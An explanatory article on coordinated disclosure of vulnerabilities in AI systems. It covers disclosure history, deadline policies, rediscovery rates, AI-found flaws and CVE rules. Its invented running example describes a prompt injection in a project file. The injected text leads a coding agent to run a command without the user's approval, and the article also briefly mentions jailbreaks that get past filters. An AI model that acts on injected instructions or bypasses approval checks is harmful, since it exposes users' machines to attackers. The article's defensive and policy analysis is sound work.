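# Coordinated disclosure and re-disclosure of vulnerabilities in AI systems

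## Who reports a vulnerability, who fixes it and who tells the public

A vulnerability is a weakness in a computer system that lets someone break its security rules, for instance by reading files they shouldn't have access to. When an outsider finds one, the usual way of handling it is coordinated disclosure. The outsider tells the developer privately, the developer has a limited time to fix the flaw, and the public learns of it afterwards. The practice began with ordinary software, and AI developers have since adopted it. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 reporting systems, including the channels that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run for such reports.

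Deciding when to tell the public about a flaw is hard. Announcing it before a remedy exists helps attackers, but staying silent leaves users unable to judge their risk. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has passed reports between outsiders and developers for decades, yet it offers no formula for the timing. *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* calls disclosure a "wicked problem", meaning one whose requirements are incomplete, contradictory and changing.

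### One report from start to finish

Suppose a company called Larkfield sells an AI coding agent that runs on a programmer's computer. The agent sends text to a large language model on Larkfield's servers and uses the answers to edit files and run commands. It should ask the user before running any command the user has not already allowed. Ines, a security researcher, opens a software project she has downloaded and sees the agent run a command without asking. She finds two causes. The model treated text in a project file as an instruction, which is a case of prompt injection, and the agent's approval check had a gap. Larkfield, Ines and the flaw are invented, but the steps that follow are the usual ones.

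Ines, the finder, now needs to know where to send her report. Many developers list contact details for security reports in a standard text file on their website, named security.txt. Ines tests only as much as she must to confirm the problem, then writes a report with a summary of the flaw, a minimal demonstration and an estimate of the harm it could do. Once she sends it, she and Larkfield are under an embargo, which means both keep the details private.

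Larkfield should answer quickly. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and four partner agencies in the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and Britain suggest replying within two to three business days in *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026). They also advise developers to keep security reports out of customer support, where staff may overlook them or leak them by accident.

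Larkfield's security staff then triage the report. They try to reproduce the flaw, judge how serious it is and rank it against other work. Many reports go no further. Some lack the detail needed to reproduce the flaw, and others, as CERT/CC observes, describe a problem that the developer already knows about or is already fixing. Ines cannot see Larkfield's records, so she depends on what its staff choose to tell her. Suppose they confirm the flaw.

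The engineers then repair the approval check. CISA and its partners recommend that a developer share the fix with the finder before release, so she can test it, and that the engineers look for other flaws of the same class. Both steps are worthwhile because a first patch can be incomplete or introduce a new vulnerability. Google Project Zero, a team at Google that searches for flaws in widely used software, reports several such cases and offers developers help in checking patches for that reason (Google Project Zero, 2019).

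Larkfield releases the new version together with an advisory, a public notice for users. A good advisory describes the flaw, lists the affected versions, gives the root cause and severity, says whether anyone is already exploiting the flaw, and explains the remedy. It also includes a CVE ID (the flaw's number in a public catalogue) and credits Ines if she agrees. Users install the update, and Ines publishes her own account on the agreed date. If attackers had begun to use the flaw before then, everyone would have had strong grounds to publish sooner.

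CERT/CC divides this work among five roles: finder, reporter, vendor, deployer and coordinator. The finder and the reporter are often the same person. The vendor is the developer, and the deployer is whoever must install the patch, which for a coding agent usually means the user or the user's employer. The coordinator is a third party that helps the others contact each other and reach agreement. In CERT/CC's table of tasks, only the vendor prepares patches and only the deployer installs them, but the finder, reporter, vendor and coordinator can each publish an advisory.

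### How the practice arose

In the early years of computer networks, people who found flaws told the developers privately and left the rest to them. On 2 November 1988 the Morris worm, a self-replicating program written by a Cornell graduate student, spread across the network that preceded today's internet by exploiting four weaknesses. Communications of the ACM's *Computer Security* recounts that a warning from Harvard took 26 hours to reach MIT, three miles away. Two scientists at DARPA, the US defence research agency, led the response and recommended a permanent team. DARPA set up the Computer Emergency Response Team at Carnegie Mellon on 14 November. DARPA (1988) announced that December that the team would respond to emergencies and also serve as a focal point for finding and repairing vulnerabilities.

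CERT became a clearing house that checked reports, alerted developers and published the details once a fix existed. A developer could therefore keep a flaw secret permanently by never fixing it. Schneier (2001), in *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure*, recalls that many flaws stayed open for years and that some developers threatened researchers who wanted to disclose them. Frustration with this produced the full disclosure movement, whose members published complete details to everyone at once, often on the Bugtraq mailing list, whether or not a fix existed.

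Microsoft's Scott Culp called the result "information anarchy" in 2001 and pointed to Code Red, Nimda and other malicious programs that followed published demonstrations. Defenders of full disclosure replied that he assumed researchers always find flaws first, when attackers have sometimes known of them for months or years. Schneier, a cryptographer who sided with the defenders with reservations, proposed comparing the two positions by plotting the danger from a flaw against time, from its discovery until users have patched. He called the area under the curve the "window of exposure". Secrecy is meant to limit the danger while the flaw remains unpatched, and publication is meant to shorten that period by embarrassing the developer into a quick repair.

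Which approach works better depends on how often attackers find the same flaws independently and how quickly developers fix them without pressure. Schneier's evidence on developers' speed comes from his memory as a practitioner, not from measurement. Google Project Zero reports a similar experience. Its researchers had let developers set the disclosure date for more than a decade, and many fixes took over six months while some never came. This is only one group's experience, but the group gave that approach a long trial.

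Two changes around the turn of the century gave the practice its present shape. In January 1999 David Mann and Steven Christey of MITRE, a US research corporation, proposed a common list of vulnerabilities. The CVE list opened to the public that September with 321 entries, according to CVE's *History*. It gave developers, researchers and makers of security tools one name for each flaw. In October 2000 CERT/CC dropped its condition that a patch must exist before it published a vulnerability, and said it would publish within 45 days even without one, according to *CERT will publicize all new security vulnerabilities within 45 days* (Menke, 2000).

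The compromise between secrecy and full disclosure was first called "responsible disclosure". In *Announcing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010), Microsoft replaced "responsible" with "coordinated", saying that arguments over who was responsible got in the way of cooperation. The new name did not settle who decides when the embargo ends. Microsoft's definition sets no deadline and allows early publication of details only when attacks are under way. CERT/CC uses the same name for a process that can end in publication without a patch. Schneier had argued for a deadline in a 2007 essay, *Schneier: Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'*, because he thought giving a developer advance notice works only as long as full disclosure remains the threat.

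### When the developer does not answer

Two international standards describe what a developer ought to do. Standard 29147 (ISO/IEC, 2018) covers how to receive reports and how to publish information about remedies. Standard 30111 (ISO/IEC, 2019) covers the steps in between, investigating a report and repairing the flaw. Neither standard is binding by itself, and 29147 applies to vendors "who choose to practice vulnerability disclosure". Both are under revision. The current 30111 is for vendors, while ISO/IEC's working draft of its successor is for anyone involved in handling vulnerabilities and adds disclosure to the title.

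A standard for cooperative developers is little help to a finder whose emails go unanswered. CERT/CC's *Unresponsive Vendor* covers developers that reply at first and then stop. It counts a developer as non-responsive if the finder has tried repeatedly to make contact and has heard nothing for at least two weeks. In addition, an agreed embargo date must have passed or, if no date was set, six weeks must have passed since the developer's last reply. The finder may then bring in a coordinator or publish, preferably after sending the developer a copy a few days ahead.

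If Ines turned to CERT/CC, its staff would first check her report and decide whether to take the case. They decline some valid reports because the flaw is minor or they lack the time. If they accepted, they would contact Larkfield and plan a publication date. If Larkfield never replied, CERT/CC would try to alert other companies that build on the product, send Larkfield a reminder and then publish a Vulnerability Note. If Larkfield disputed the finding, CERT/CC would post the company's authenticated statement alongside its own assessment, as it commits to do in its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*. Ines would give up control over what CERT/CC publishes and when, but she could still publish on her own at any time.

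A coordinator offers a known name, contacts and the ability to publish, but it cannot write the patch or force the developer to write one. Government agencies can do somewhat more. CISA runs its own coordination programme, and the US Federal Trade Commission has taken legal action against the hardware maker ASUS, in part because the company had no adequate process for receiving reports from outside researchers.

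### Disclosure policies and bug bounties

A vulnerability disclosure policy sets out where finders should send a report, which systems they may test, what they must not do and how long the developer expects to take. It should also contain a "safe harbour", a promise not to pursue legal action against researchers who follow the rules in good faith. The policy does not have to offer payment. For example, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) publishes a policy for its own websites that offers no monetary reward.

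A bug bounty programme pays people who report vulnerabilities. A developer may run one alongside its disclosure policy or through an outside platform, and payment often comes with conditions such as confidentiality. CISA and its partners favour bounties as an incentive, but they warn developers against blanket non-disclosure agreements and ask them to check that a platform's terms allow coordinated disclosure. They also object to silent fixes, which are security repairs released without being announced. The warning about non-disclosure agreements matters because of Schneier's argument about threats. A finder who has signed away the right to publish can no longer press a slow developer by threatening to do so, whatever the policy's timetable. If the developer rejects the report, she may go unpaid and still be barred from publishing.

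### Where an AI system can fail

Ines's report concerned one product, but different people control different parts of that product. In *Securing the AI Agent*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) sort an agent's weak points into infrastructure, the tools and protocols it uses, its behaviour, and the model. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) groups 13 types of vulnerability into four layers by the component where each arises, and cautions that an attack may pass from one layer to another. For disclosure, it is more useful to group vulnerabilities by who can fix them.

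| Where the flaw lies | Example | Who can repair it | What a user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | It takes text in a file for an instruction | The company that trains it | Wait, or switch to another model |
| Safeguards | A jailbreak gets past a filter | The company that runs them | Wait, or add a filter of their own |
| Application or agent | A command runs without approval | The agent's developer | Install the new version |
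| Third-party library | A component mishandles a malformed file | The library's maintainers, then each developer that ships it | Update the library, or wait for a new version of the agent |
| Hosted service | One customer can read another's data | The company that operates it | Wait, or stop using the service |

The application, the libraries and the hosted service contain ordinary code, and a flaw there is usually a mistake that an engineer can locate and correct. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that data, rather than a programmer's logic, shapes the model, which makes its vulnerabilities harder to pin down, though they are often easy to exploit. Some safeguards are changes to the model itself, such as training it to refuse certain requests, and others are separate classifiers that screen its inputs and outputs (Parsons 2026, *Vulnerability disclosure for AI safeguards*).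 A developer can often adjust a classifier without changing the model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, argue that companies can usually implement a fix once they learn of a jailbreak, but that safe and reliable ways to tell them are scarcer.

One model can also be used in many products. Longpre and colleagues give the example of Anthropic's Claude, which people use through a website, a programming interface and other companies' tools. Developers therefore need to know the model's version and how it was accessed, as well as its name. When a flaw affects several companies, the finder may have to report it to each of them.

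Users can patch the agent program and any libraries they manage on their own machines, but not a model or filter on someone else's servers. In that case the developer is both vendor and deployer, a dual role that CERT/CC notes for cloud providers. With open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, the developer can release a better version but cannot replace the copies people already have, so each user must decide whether to switch.

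Ines's case falls on both sides of this line. Larkfield could close the gap in the approval check with a new version of the agent, which users must install and which she can test on her own computer. It could also train the model on its own servers to ignore instructions in project files, and users wouldn't have to do anything. It might do only one of these. If Larkfield fixed the agent without announcing it, users would have no particular reason to update. An unannounced fix to the model would reach everyone at once, but users would not learn that they had been exposed. Ines could only repeat her test and guess from the results whether Larkfield had repaired the cause or only blocked her example.

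## Disclosure deadlines and how they are set

Ines and Larkfield agreed on a publication date, but many finders instead tell the developer in the first report when they will publish. This disclosure deadline holds whether or not a fix exists by then.

How long a developer has before a flaw is disclosed depends on who reports it. CERT/CC allows 45 days and Project Zero allows 90. The Zero Day Initiative (ZDI), a programme of the security company TrendAI that acquires flaws and reports them to developers, allows 120. Anthropic, which uses its Claude models to look for flaws in other people's software, currently allows 90 days. For reports it sends from 1 January 2027, it will allow 30 days for critical or high-severity flaws and 45 days for others. The finders set these deadlines themselves, separately from the laws that require some developers to notify authorities within a set time.

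### What starts and stops the clock

The disclosure period usually starts when the finder writes to the developer, not when the developer replies. Under Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, the 90 days run from the day the team notifies the developer. CERT/CC counts its 45 days from its own first attempt to contact the developer, so the weeks a finder has already spent sending unanswered emails do not count.

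The *Disclosure Policy* of the Zero Day Initiative (ZDI) gives a developer the full 120 days before publication only if it replies to the report. If the developer has not acknowledged the report within five business days, ZDI staff write again. After another five they may try an intermediary, and 15 business days after the first contact they may publish. For a report sent on Monday 1 March 2027, ZDI could publish on 22 March if the developer stayed silent, while a developer that replied would have until 29 June. Anthropic is more lenient. If the maintainer of an open-source project does not reply within 15 days, the company aims to bring in an outside coordinator, but it still waits for the normal deadline before publishing.

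The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, start the clock when a fix is ready rather than when the flaw is reported. According to the Linux kernel's *Security bugs*, the security team prefers to release a fix as soon as it has one. The reporter or an affected company can ask for a delay of up to seven days, or 14 in exceptional cases, to allow for testing and large rollouts. Linux distributors coordinate on a separate mailing list, where the embargo begins with the first message whether or not a fix exists. The kernel team therefore advises finders not to write to that list until the maintainers have accepted a fix.

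The disclosure deadline normally stops running once users can install a fix, but finders have to decide what counts as a fix. For open-source software, Google Project Zero usually treats a patch in the public source code as equivalent to disclosure, even if no release includes it yet. Attackers study such patches to identify the vulnerability, and they have a strong incentive to do so for popular software.

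Project Zero also stops waiting if a developer replies that a report is invalid or that it won't fix the problem. The team then publishes the details with its own assessment of the developer's response. It reasons that if the developer does not regard the report as a security matter, there is no reason to keep it secret. Project Zero says this rule has improved the quality of the triage it receives. Under the same rule, Larkfield could not have dismissed Ines's report as intended behaviour and still expected her to keep quiet about it. ZDI also refuses to keep a flaw secret just because a developer does not want to address it, and offers to work with the developer on publishing workarounds.

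### The same report under each policy

Suppose a finder reports a flaw on 1 March 2027 and the developer never fixes it. The table gives the publication date under each policy, the extra time a developer can get, and what happens if attackers are already using the flaw.

| Finder | Days allowed | Publication date | Extra time | If attackers are using the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, critical or high severity | 30 | 31 March | 14 days on request, if the developer is making progress | 7 days, with a possible 7 more |
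| Anthropic, other flaws | 45 | 15 April | The same | The same |
| CERT/CC | 45 | 15 April | Negotiable | Sooner, with no fixed number of days |
| Project Zero | 90 | 30 May | 14 days, if a fix will be ready by then | 7 days, with a possible 3 more |
| ZDI | 120 | 29 June | Rare, at ZDI's discretion | No fixed number of days for a first report |

Finders also differ in how much they publish on these dates. Project Zero makes its full technical report public. ZDI issues a limited advisory that includes ways to reduce the risk. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* distinguishes sharing details publicly "with defenders" at the deadline from publishing full technical details later, but does not specify how much the earlier notice will contain.

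If the developer released a fix on day 40 (10 April), Project Zero would wait 30 days for users to install it and publish on 10 May, 20 days before the original deadline. A fix on day 83 would instead postpone publication to day 113.

Under Anthropic's new rules, the outcome depends on severity. For a medium or low-severity flaw, the fix arrives before the 45-day deadline, so Anthropic could share details on 10 April and would generally withhold the full technical account until 10 May. For a critical or high-severity flaw, the deadline passed on 31 March, so Anthropic could have shared details ten days before users had a patch. The developer could avoid that by asking for the 14-day extension, which would move the deadline to 14 April. Anthropic generally defers to the maintainer when they disagree about severity, so a maintainer who rates a flaw medium rather than high also gets 15 more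 days.

Project Zero grants a 14-day extension, which it calls a grace period, only if the developer commits to releasing a fix within those 14 days. If the fix arrives on day 100, Project Zero publishes the details on day 120, which leaves users 20 days to install it instead of 30. If the developer expects to need more than the extra 14 days, Project Zero publishes on day 90.

Deadlines are shorter when attackers are already exploiting a flaw, because secrecy no longer keeps it from everyone who would misuse it. In these cases, Project Zero gives the developer seven days to release a patch. If the developer meets that deadline, Project Zero publishes details 30 days after the patch. If the developer uses the three-day grace period, Project Zero publishes them on day 37. CERT/CC also publishes earlier if it sees evidence of exploitation, and allows more time when a fix requires changes to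 a technical standard or to core parts of an operating system.

None of these deadlines is based on a measurement of how long a fix should take. ZDI originally set no deadline. When it introduced a six-month one, it had 31 high-risk flaws that had waited more than a year for a patch, according to Dark Reading's *Researchers Throw Down Vulnerability-Disclosure Gauntlet*. Google's researchers had already chosen 60 days. Mike Reavey, who then ran Microsoft's security response centre, objected that some flaws take much longer to fix than others and that patches need heavy testing. CERT/CC defends its 45-day deadline on similar grounds. It considers the deadline already hard enough for a large organisation to meet and does not think a shorter one would realistically help. Anthropic's new 30-day deadline for the most serious flaws goes against that judgement.

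### Whether developers meet the deadlines

Project Zero has published the fullest record of how developers respond to disclosure deadlines. By 29 July 2025, it had reported 2,131 vulnerabilities under a 90-day deadline and disclosed 95 of them without a patch. It introduced grace periods on 13 February 2015. Of the 1,927 vulnerabilities reported since then, developers fixed 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 during the grace period. The team includes both groups in its figure of 96.9% fixed under deadline.

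The grace period accounts for most of the apparent improvement. Subtracting the later figures from the totals leaves 204 reports from before February 2015, and Project Zero disclosed 35 of them (17%) without a patch. Afterwards, only 3% were unpatched at disclosure, but 15% had still missed the original 90-day deadline. The deadline may still have an effect, since developers who know they can have 104 days may plan for 104. But the 96.9% figure measures how often developers finish within about 15 weeks, and it includes no comparison with developers who had no deadline.

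Project Zero also credits its policy with two improvements. One developer responded 40% faster over a seven-year period, and another doubled the frequency of its security updates. Project Zero does not identify either company, and other changes at the companies may have contributed to these improvements.

The team lists only ten exceptions to its rule among 2,103 cases. It allowed 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, a family of flaws in computer processors, 145 days for a flaw in Apple's operating systems, and between 136 and 174 days for four flaws in Samsung's Exynos modems. The other four exceptions had a seven-day deadline because attackers were already exploiting the flaws, and the team allowed between 23 and 101 days for those. Google made all ten decisions, and although each may have been fair, a developer who wants more time has nobody else to ask.

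In a trial that began in July 2025, Project Zero publicly names the developer and product within about a week of reporting a flaw, and gives the dates of the report and the deadline. Project Zero's Tim Willis explained that one company often writes a fix that other companies must then build into their own products. A phone maker that learns of a report to its chip supplier can start asking when the patch will arrive. The notices contain no technical details, and Willis does not expect them to help attackers. He conceded that they bring unwelcome attention to developers who supply no one else, since only those developers can fix the problem.

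Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* lists the reports under this trial, and on 3 November 2026 it showed six that had passed their deadlines unfixed, five of them concerning Google's own Android or Pixel products. Project Zero sets Google the same deadlines as everyone else, and the list suggests that it records Google's failures openly. The list also shows that a deadline set by colleagues at the same company doesn't guarantee a fix.

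### Whether publicity speeds up patches

Companies that work with Project Zero are mostly large and may give its reports special treatment, so a broader sample is useful. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006) combined vulnerability records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a security information service, to test whether disclosure changed how fast developers patched. It found that disclosure made a developer 137% more likely to patch, and that instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Developers also patched severe flaws faster and responded more slowly to flaws that CERT/CC had not handled.

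Finders don't choose at random which flaws to publish, which makes the effect of disclosure hard to measure. The Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) found that, in the researchers' data from 2001 to 2003, publicly disclosed flaws went unpatched for longer than private ones. It suggests that finders reported the most dangerous flaws privately and developers gave those priority. It then fitted a model that adjusts for severity and concluded that patches for private flaws took 35% longer on average, or 63% longer in a revised version.

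That conclusion looks doubtful. He used a Cox model, in which a positive coefficient means the patch comes sooner. The averaged effect of private disclosure is positive, which would mean privately disclosed flaws were patched faster, unless he coded the variable the other way round. The model also explains little of the variation in patch times, with an R² of 0.15, or 0.23 after revision. The finding by Arora and colleagues is better evidence that publicity hastens patches, but it is about developers of more than 20 years ago. It also measures the effect of publication itself, whereas a deadline is meant to work through the threat of publication.

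### Whether publishing without a fix harms users

The old objection to full disclosure applies to deadlines too. A finder who publishes before a patch is available accepts a risk on behalf of users who had no say, in order to push developers to release patches faster in future.

Project Zero replies that publishing flaws when developers miss its deadlines has had a neutral effect on what attackers can do in the short term. A modern attack on a phone or browser usually combines several flaws into a chain, and the team typically publishes only one of them. Anyone skilled enough to build the rest of the chain could usually find a substitute for the published flaw. The patch also tends to arrive soon after the missed deadline, and attackers who use a published flaw run a growing risk of detection. If publishing a handful of unfixed flaws does little harm and the threat of publication makes developers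 fix all the others faster, users benefit overall.

Some of this is persuasive, but Project Zero gives no figures for how often attackers reuse what it publishes. Its claim about late patches also has recent exceptions. On 3 November 2026, four of the Pixel reports on its list were 98 to 141 days past their deadlines.

The argument is weakest for the sort of flaw Ines found. Project Zero acknowledges that opportunistic attackers prefer design flaws, logic errors and other problems that need little further work. A prompt injection that makes a coding agent run a command without approval is close to a complete attack, and anyone who can edit a project file could try it. Publishing its details before a fix would help unskilled attackers much more than publishing one bug in a browser exploit chain. A finder could reduce the harm by releasing a limited advisory with mitigation advice, as ZDI does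 at its deadline. Users could then switch off the affected feature without attackers getting a working example.

### How often someone else finds the same flaw

Rediscovery occurs when two or more parties independently find the same flaw. It affects how long an embargo should last, as well as the older question of whether to keep a flaw secret or publish it.

Two studies published in 2017 estimated how likely others are to discover a flaw that someone has already found. Both considered whether governments should keep flaws secret for spying. The RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, studied one group's private stockpile of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws the developer does not yet know about) from 2002 to 2016. It estimated a 5.7% chance that others would discover a given flaw within a year. CyberScoop reports RAND's figures as 0.87% after 90 days and 40% after 14 years.

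*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) reached a higher number by counting flaws that more than one party had reported in widely used software. The first version covered more than 4,300 vulnerabilities in Chrome, Firefox, Android and OpenSSL and, according to Naked Security, put rediscovery within a year at 15% to 20%. Within weeks, *What You See Is What You Get* (Herr and Schneier, 2017) acknowledged two mistakes in the study. The revised version in October put the rate at 12.7% overall, 10.8% for Chrome and 21.9% for Android.

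The two studies looked at different kinds of flaws. RAND's came from specialists who had reasons to choose flaws that others would struggle to find, while Herr and colleagues counted flaws in products that many people were searching. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* notes that RAND's dataset was small and possibly unusual, and that how often a flaw becomes public is not quite what critics of government secrecy want to know. Neither study captures attackers who find a flaw and keep it secret.

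The choice of period matters too, as RAND's Lillian Ablon pointed out when she and Trey Herr presented their results together in Herr and Ablon (2017), in *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*. An annual rate can be converted into a chance over a shorter embargo. Let r be the chance that someone else finds a flaw within a year. The chance that nobody does is 1 − r, and if the risk is the same every day, the chance that nobody does in T days is (1 − r)^(T/365). The chance of at least one rediscovery during the embargo is therefore

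1 − (1 − r)^(T/365).

The table applies this to the deadlines above. It treats the two figures from Herr and colleagues as annual rates, which is a simplification. The last row is an invented case in which the chance of rediscovery is 10% every week.

| Annual rate r | 30 days | 45 days | 90 days | 120 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (RAND) | 0.5% | 0.7% | 1.4% | 1.9% |
| 12.7% (Herr and colleagues, all products) | 1.1% | 1.7% | 3.3% | 4.4% |
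| 21.9% (Herr and colleagues, Android) | 2.0% | 3.0% | 5.9% | 7.8% |
| 99.6% (invented, 10% a week) | 36% | 49% | 74% | 84% |

At the rediscovery rate RAND reported, cutting an embargo from 90 days to 30 would prevent rediscovery in about 1% of cases, which hardly justifies rushing a patch. In the hypothetical example, it would prevent rediscovery more than a third of the time.

Herr and colleagues found that more than 60% of rediscoveries for Chrome and Android came in the first month after the original disclosure, rather than being spread evenly over time. For Android, that implies at least a 13% chance of rediscovery in the first month, compared with 2% from the formula. This raises the estimated danger but weakens the case for a 30-day deadline in particular, because most of the overlap would occur before even that deadline expired, and avoiding it would require a fix within days.

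### The debate over flaws that AI finds

These estimates come from a time when people did most of the searching. On 28 April 2026 Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for the open-source cloud software OpenStack, asked the oss-security mailing list whether an embargo still made sense for flaws found with a language model. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Stanley, 2026) describes a deluge of reports of such flaws. He suspected that other people could easily find the same ones with the same tools. He also worried that AI companies train on what users type, so a maintainer who asked a public chatbot for help with a secret patch might eventually leak it to other users.

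Several developers replied that rediscovery was already happening. Clemens Lang, who works on cryptography at Red Hat, said that separate groups using language models were reporting the same flaws while the first report was still under embargo. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel developer, said the kernel team saw duplicates from different groups in the few days it took to merge a fix. In a related kernel discussion headed *Documentation*, the maintainer Willy Tarreau said there had been about one duplicate a day over the previous week. He had also asked a model on his own computer to look for a certain class of flaw in the kernel's networking code, and without any hint from him it found one that others had recently published.

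Jacob Bachmeyer drew the strongest conclusion on the list, that maintainers should refuse embargoes for flaws found with public language models and write the patch in the open. He argued that maintainers cannot know who else has run the same tool and kept the result, and that working in secret slows them down. The kernel team has adopted much of this position. Its current instructions require finders who used AI to treat the flaw as public, because such flaws often reach the team from several researchers on the same day. Finders must still withhold the reproducer, a working demonstration of the flaw, and give it to maintainers only on request. Alan Coopersmith of Oracle pointed out that the developers of three widely used DNS servers, which translate website names into network addresses, seemed to agree.

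The most persistent objections came from the sales address of ROI AI, a company that said it had reported about a dozen flaws to OpenStack without hearing that any was a duplicate. It called publishing unfixed flaws negligent because this puts maintainers under time pressure and helps attackers. Bachmeyer doubted that he was arguing with a person. The company had something to sell, and a dozen reports to one project is a small sample, but publication does help attackers. If one other researcher has found a flaw, that doesn't mean every attacker has, and publication reveals it to the rest.

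Stanley's final view was more cautious than his first message suggested. Colleagues had told him that new information took around six months to get into public models, longer than his projects' 90-day maximum embargo, and that some business contracts with AI companies promise to keep customers' data separate. Searching with a model also takes time and money. But his team was so overloaded that it was accidentally breaking embargoes, and public reports would let more people help with the fixes. He decided to keep embargoes but use them only when necessary.

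These observations come from people who handle the reports, and several of them agree. None of them gave the share of AI-found flaws that a second group also reported, so the exchange provides no new value for r. The kernel is also among the software most heavily searched for flaws, and a small company's coding agent may attract far fewer finders. But where separate groups report a flaw within days of each other, a 30-day embargo protects users little better than a 90-day one.

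### How fast maintainers can fix what AI finds

A shorter embargo helps users only if the developer can produce a fix sooner. Anthropic's published totals for open-source software show that its models find flaws much faster than maintainers patch them. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 projects, more than twice as many as Project Zero reported in over a decade. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 and patched 629, or about 12% of those reported.

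The 12% is not a failure rate comparable with Project Zero's figures, because Anthropic had sent some of the reports only days earlier and its totals do not show how many had passed their deadlines. Not all 5,087 findings are confirmed flaws. Outside security firms had checked 1,862 of them before Anthropic reported them, but Anthropic sent the other 3,225 to maintainers without that independent check. The number of distinct findings is also uncertain. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* explains that three of its totals fell between October and November, partly because many of the reported findings turned out to be duplicates of the company's other findings.

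Finders also need people to check candidate flaws. Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidates, and the outside firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic had reported fewer than a third of the confirmed flaws, and it says human triage limits how fast it can report them. Hiring more reviewers would move the queue from Anthropic to the maintainers, many of whom are volunteers with other jobs.

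If 680 projects have patched 629 flaws in a year, giving them 30 days instead of 90 will not by itself produce more patches. It could lead to more flaws being disclosed unpatched, or push maintainers to rush out incomplete fixes. To limit this risk, Anthropic's policy is for staff to try to agree on a pace with a project before sending it many reports, and to include a suggested patch where they can. An overwhelmed maintainer can use the agreed pace to delay the start of some disclosure periods, which may help more than a 14-day extension on each.

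Others have proposed adding capacity. In June 2026 the Linux Foundation and about 20 founding members, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, launched Akrites, which *Policy Pulse* (2026) describes as a shared security response team for critical open-source projects, with one disclosure process for all of them. In an article whose abstract appears in Schneier on Security's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026), Melissa Hathaway calls for sustained investment in automated repair and for large-scale coordinated patching. Either could make 30 days realistic for more projects, if someone still checks that the patches work.

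## How a vulnerability gets a CVE identifier

Once a fix exists, or a deadline has passed without one, users need to know whether their software has the flaw, and the flaw's CVE ID helps them check. The CVE Program, which MITRE runs with funding from CISA, leaves most ID assignment to CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), organisations that may each assign IDs within an agreed scope. There were 400 CNAs in August 2024 (CVE Program, *Wiz Added as CVE Numbering Authority (CNA)*, 2024) and more than 550 by October 2026 (Kapko, *Flock can now issue CVEs for its own products*, 2026). Many are developers that assign IDs to flaws in their own products, and others are research companies, bug bounty platforms or national response teams.

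All CNAs work under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026). The current version, 4.2.0, took effect on 25 August. The programme does not require a particular disclosure policy or set a disclosure deadline. A CNA can allow a developer 30 days or 120, and some CNAs take no part in disclosure. Every CNA must publish an explanation of how it assigns IDs, and its own policy must not prevent it from following the programme's rules.

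### Which rules are binding

The rules use MUST for duties, SHOULD for recommendations and MAY for choices left to the CNA. Suppose Larkfield is a CNA that confirms Ines's report and expects her to publish, but declines to assign an ID. Assigning one in this case is a SHOULD, so Larkfield has ignored a recommendation but not breached a duty. If it had announced an ID in an advisory and then taken more than 72 hours to publish the matching record, it would have broken a MUST.

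Even then a penalty is uncertain. Each CNA answers to a Root, an organisation that supervises a group of CNAs, and Top-Level Roots such as MITRE and CISA oversee the Roots. A Root must review serious or repeated violations. The CVE Board, which approves the rules, may then revoke the CNA's status.

### From a report to a published record

The CNA first decides whether a vulnerability exists. The CVE Program defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability, or as conditions that let someone violate a security policy. The policy can be implicit, so Ines would not need Larkfield to have promised in writing that its agent asks before running commands.

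CNAs should also treat a default setting as a vulnerability if it leads to surprising security behaviour that the documentation does not properly explain, but they may exclude one that is well documented and widely known. If Larkfield shipped its agent with the approval check switched off, the CNA's decision would depend largely on how clearly Larkfield had told users.

Other CNAs should accept a developer's decision that its product has a vulnerability, but the rules do not advise them to accept a developer's denial. A CNA that cannot reach a clear decision after a good-faith effort should assign an ID so that people can discuss the problem under one name.

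The CNA with the most appropriate scope, usually the developer, must have the first opportunity to assign an ID. This is called first refusal. *Expected Impact of the CNA Rules 4.0*, a We Speak CVE podcast with CVE Board members, describes it as a new fundamental concept in the 2024 rules. A CNA that assigns an ID to a reported flaw must tell the reporter the ID. The ID can stay reserved during an embargo, but the CNA must reject it if nobody ever discloses the flaw.

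A published record must name at least one product, describe the flaw and its type, and link to a public source other than the record itself. The record therefore can't be the first public notice of a vulnerability. The CNA should publish the record within 24 hours of disclosing the ID and must do so within 72 hours. If someone else discloses the ID first, the CNA is only advised to publish within 72 hours of finding out. A flaw doesn't need a fix to get a CVE ID, so a finder who publishes when a deadline passes without a fix can still have an ID for the flaw.

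### One flaw or two

Suppose Ines finds two bugs that each let an agent run a command without approval. In one, the agent checks only the first of several commands that arrive together. In the other, a project's settings file can turn the check off. Although the harm is the same, an engineer could fix either bug without fixing the other. This makes them independently fixable, so the CNA should give them separate IDs.

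Larkfield might fix both bugs at once by rewriting the whole check, but they would still count as two. The CVE Program's *CVE Counting Rules*, an older guide, counts bugs separately if they could be fixed separately. It treats a difference in affected versions as a common sign of separate flaws. If the second bug could occur only when the first did, the two would be one vulnerability with one ID. A CNA that is unsure whether two bugs can be fixed independently should also assign a single ID.

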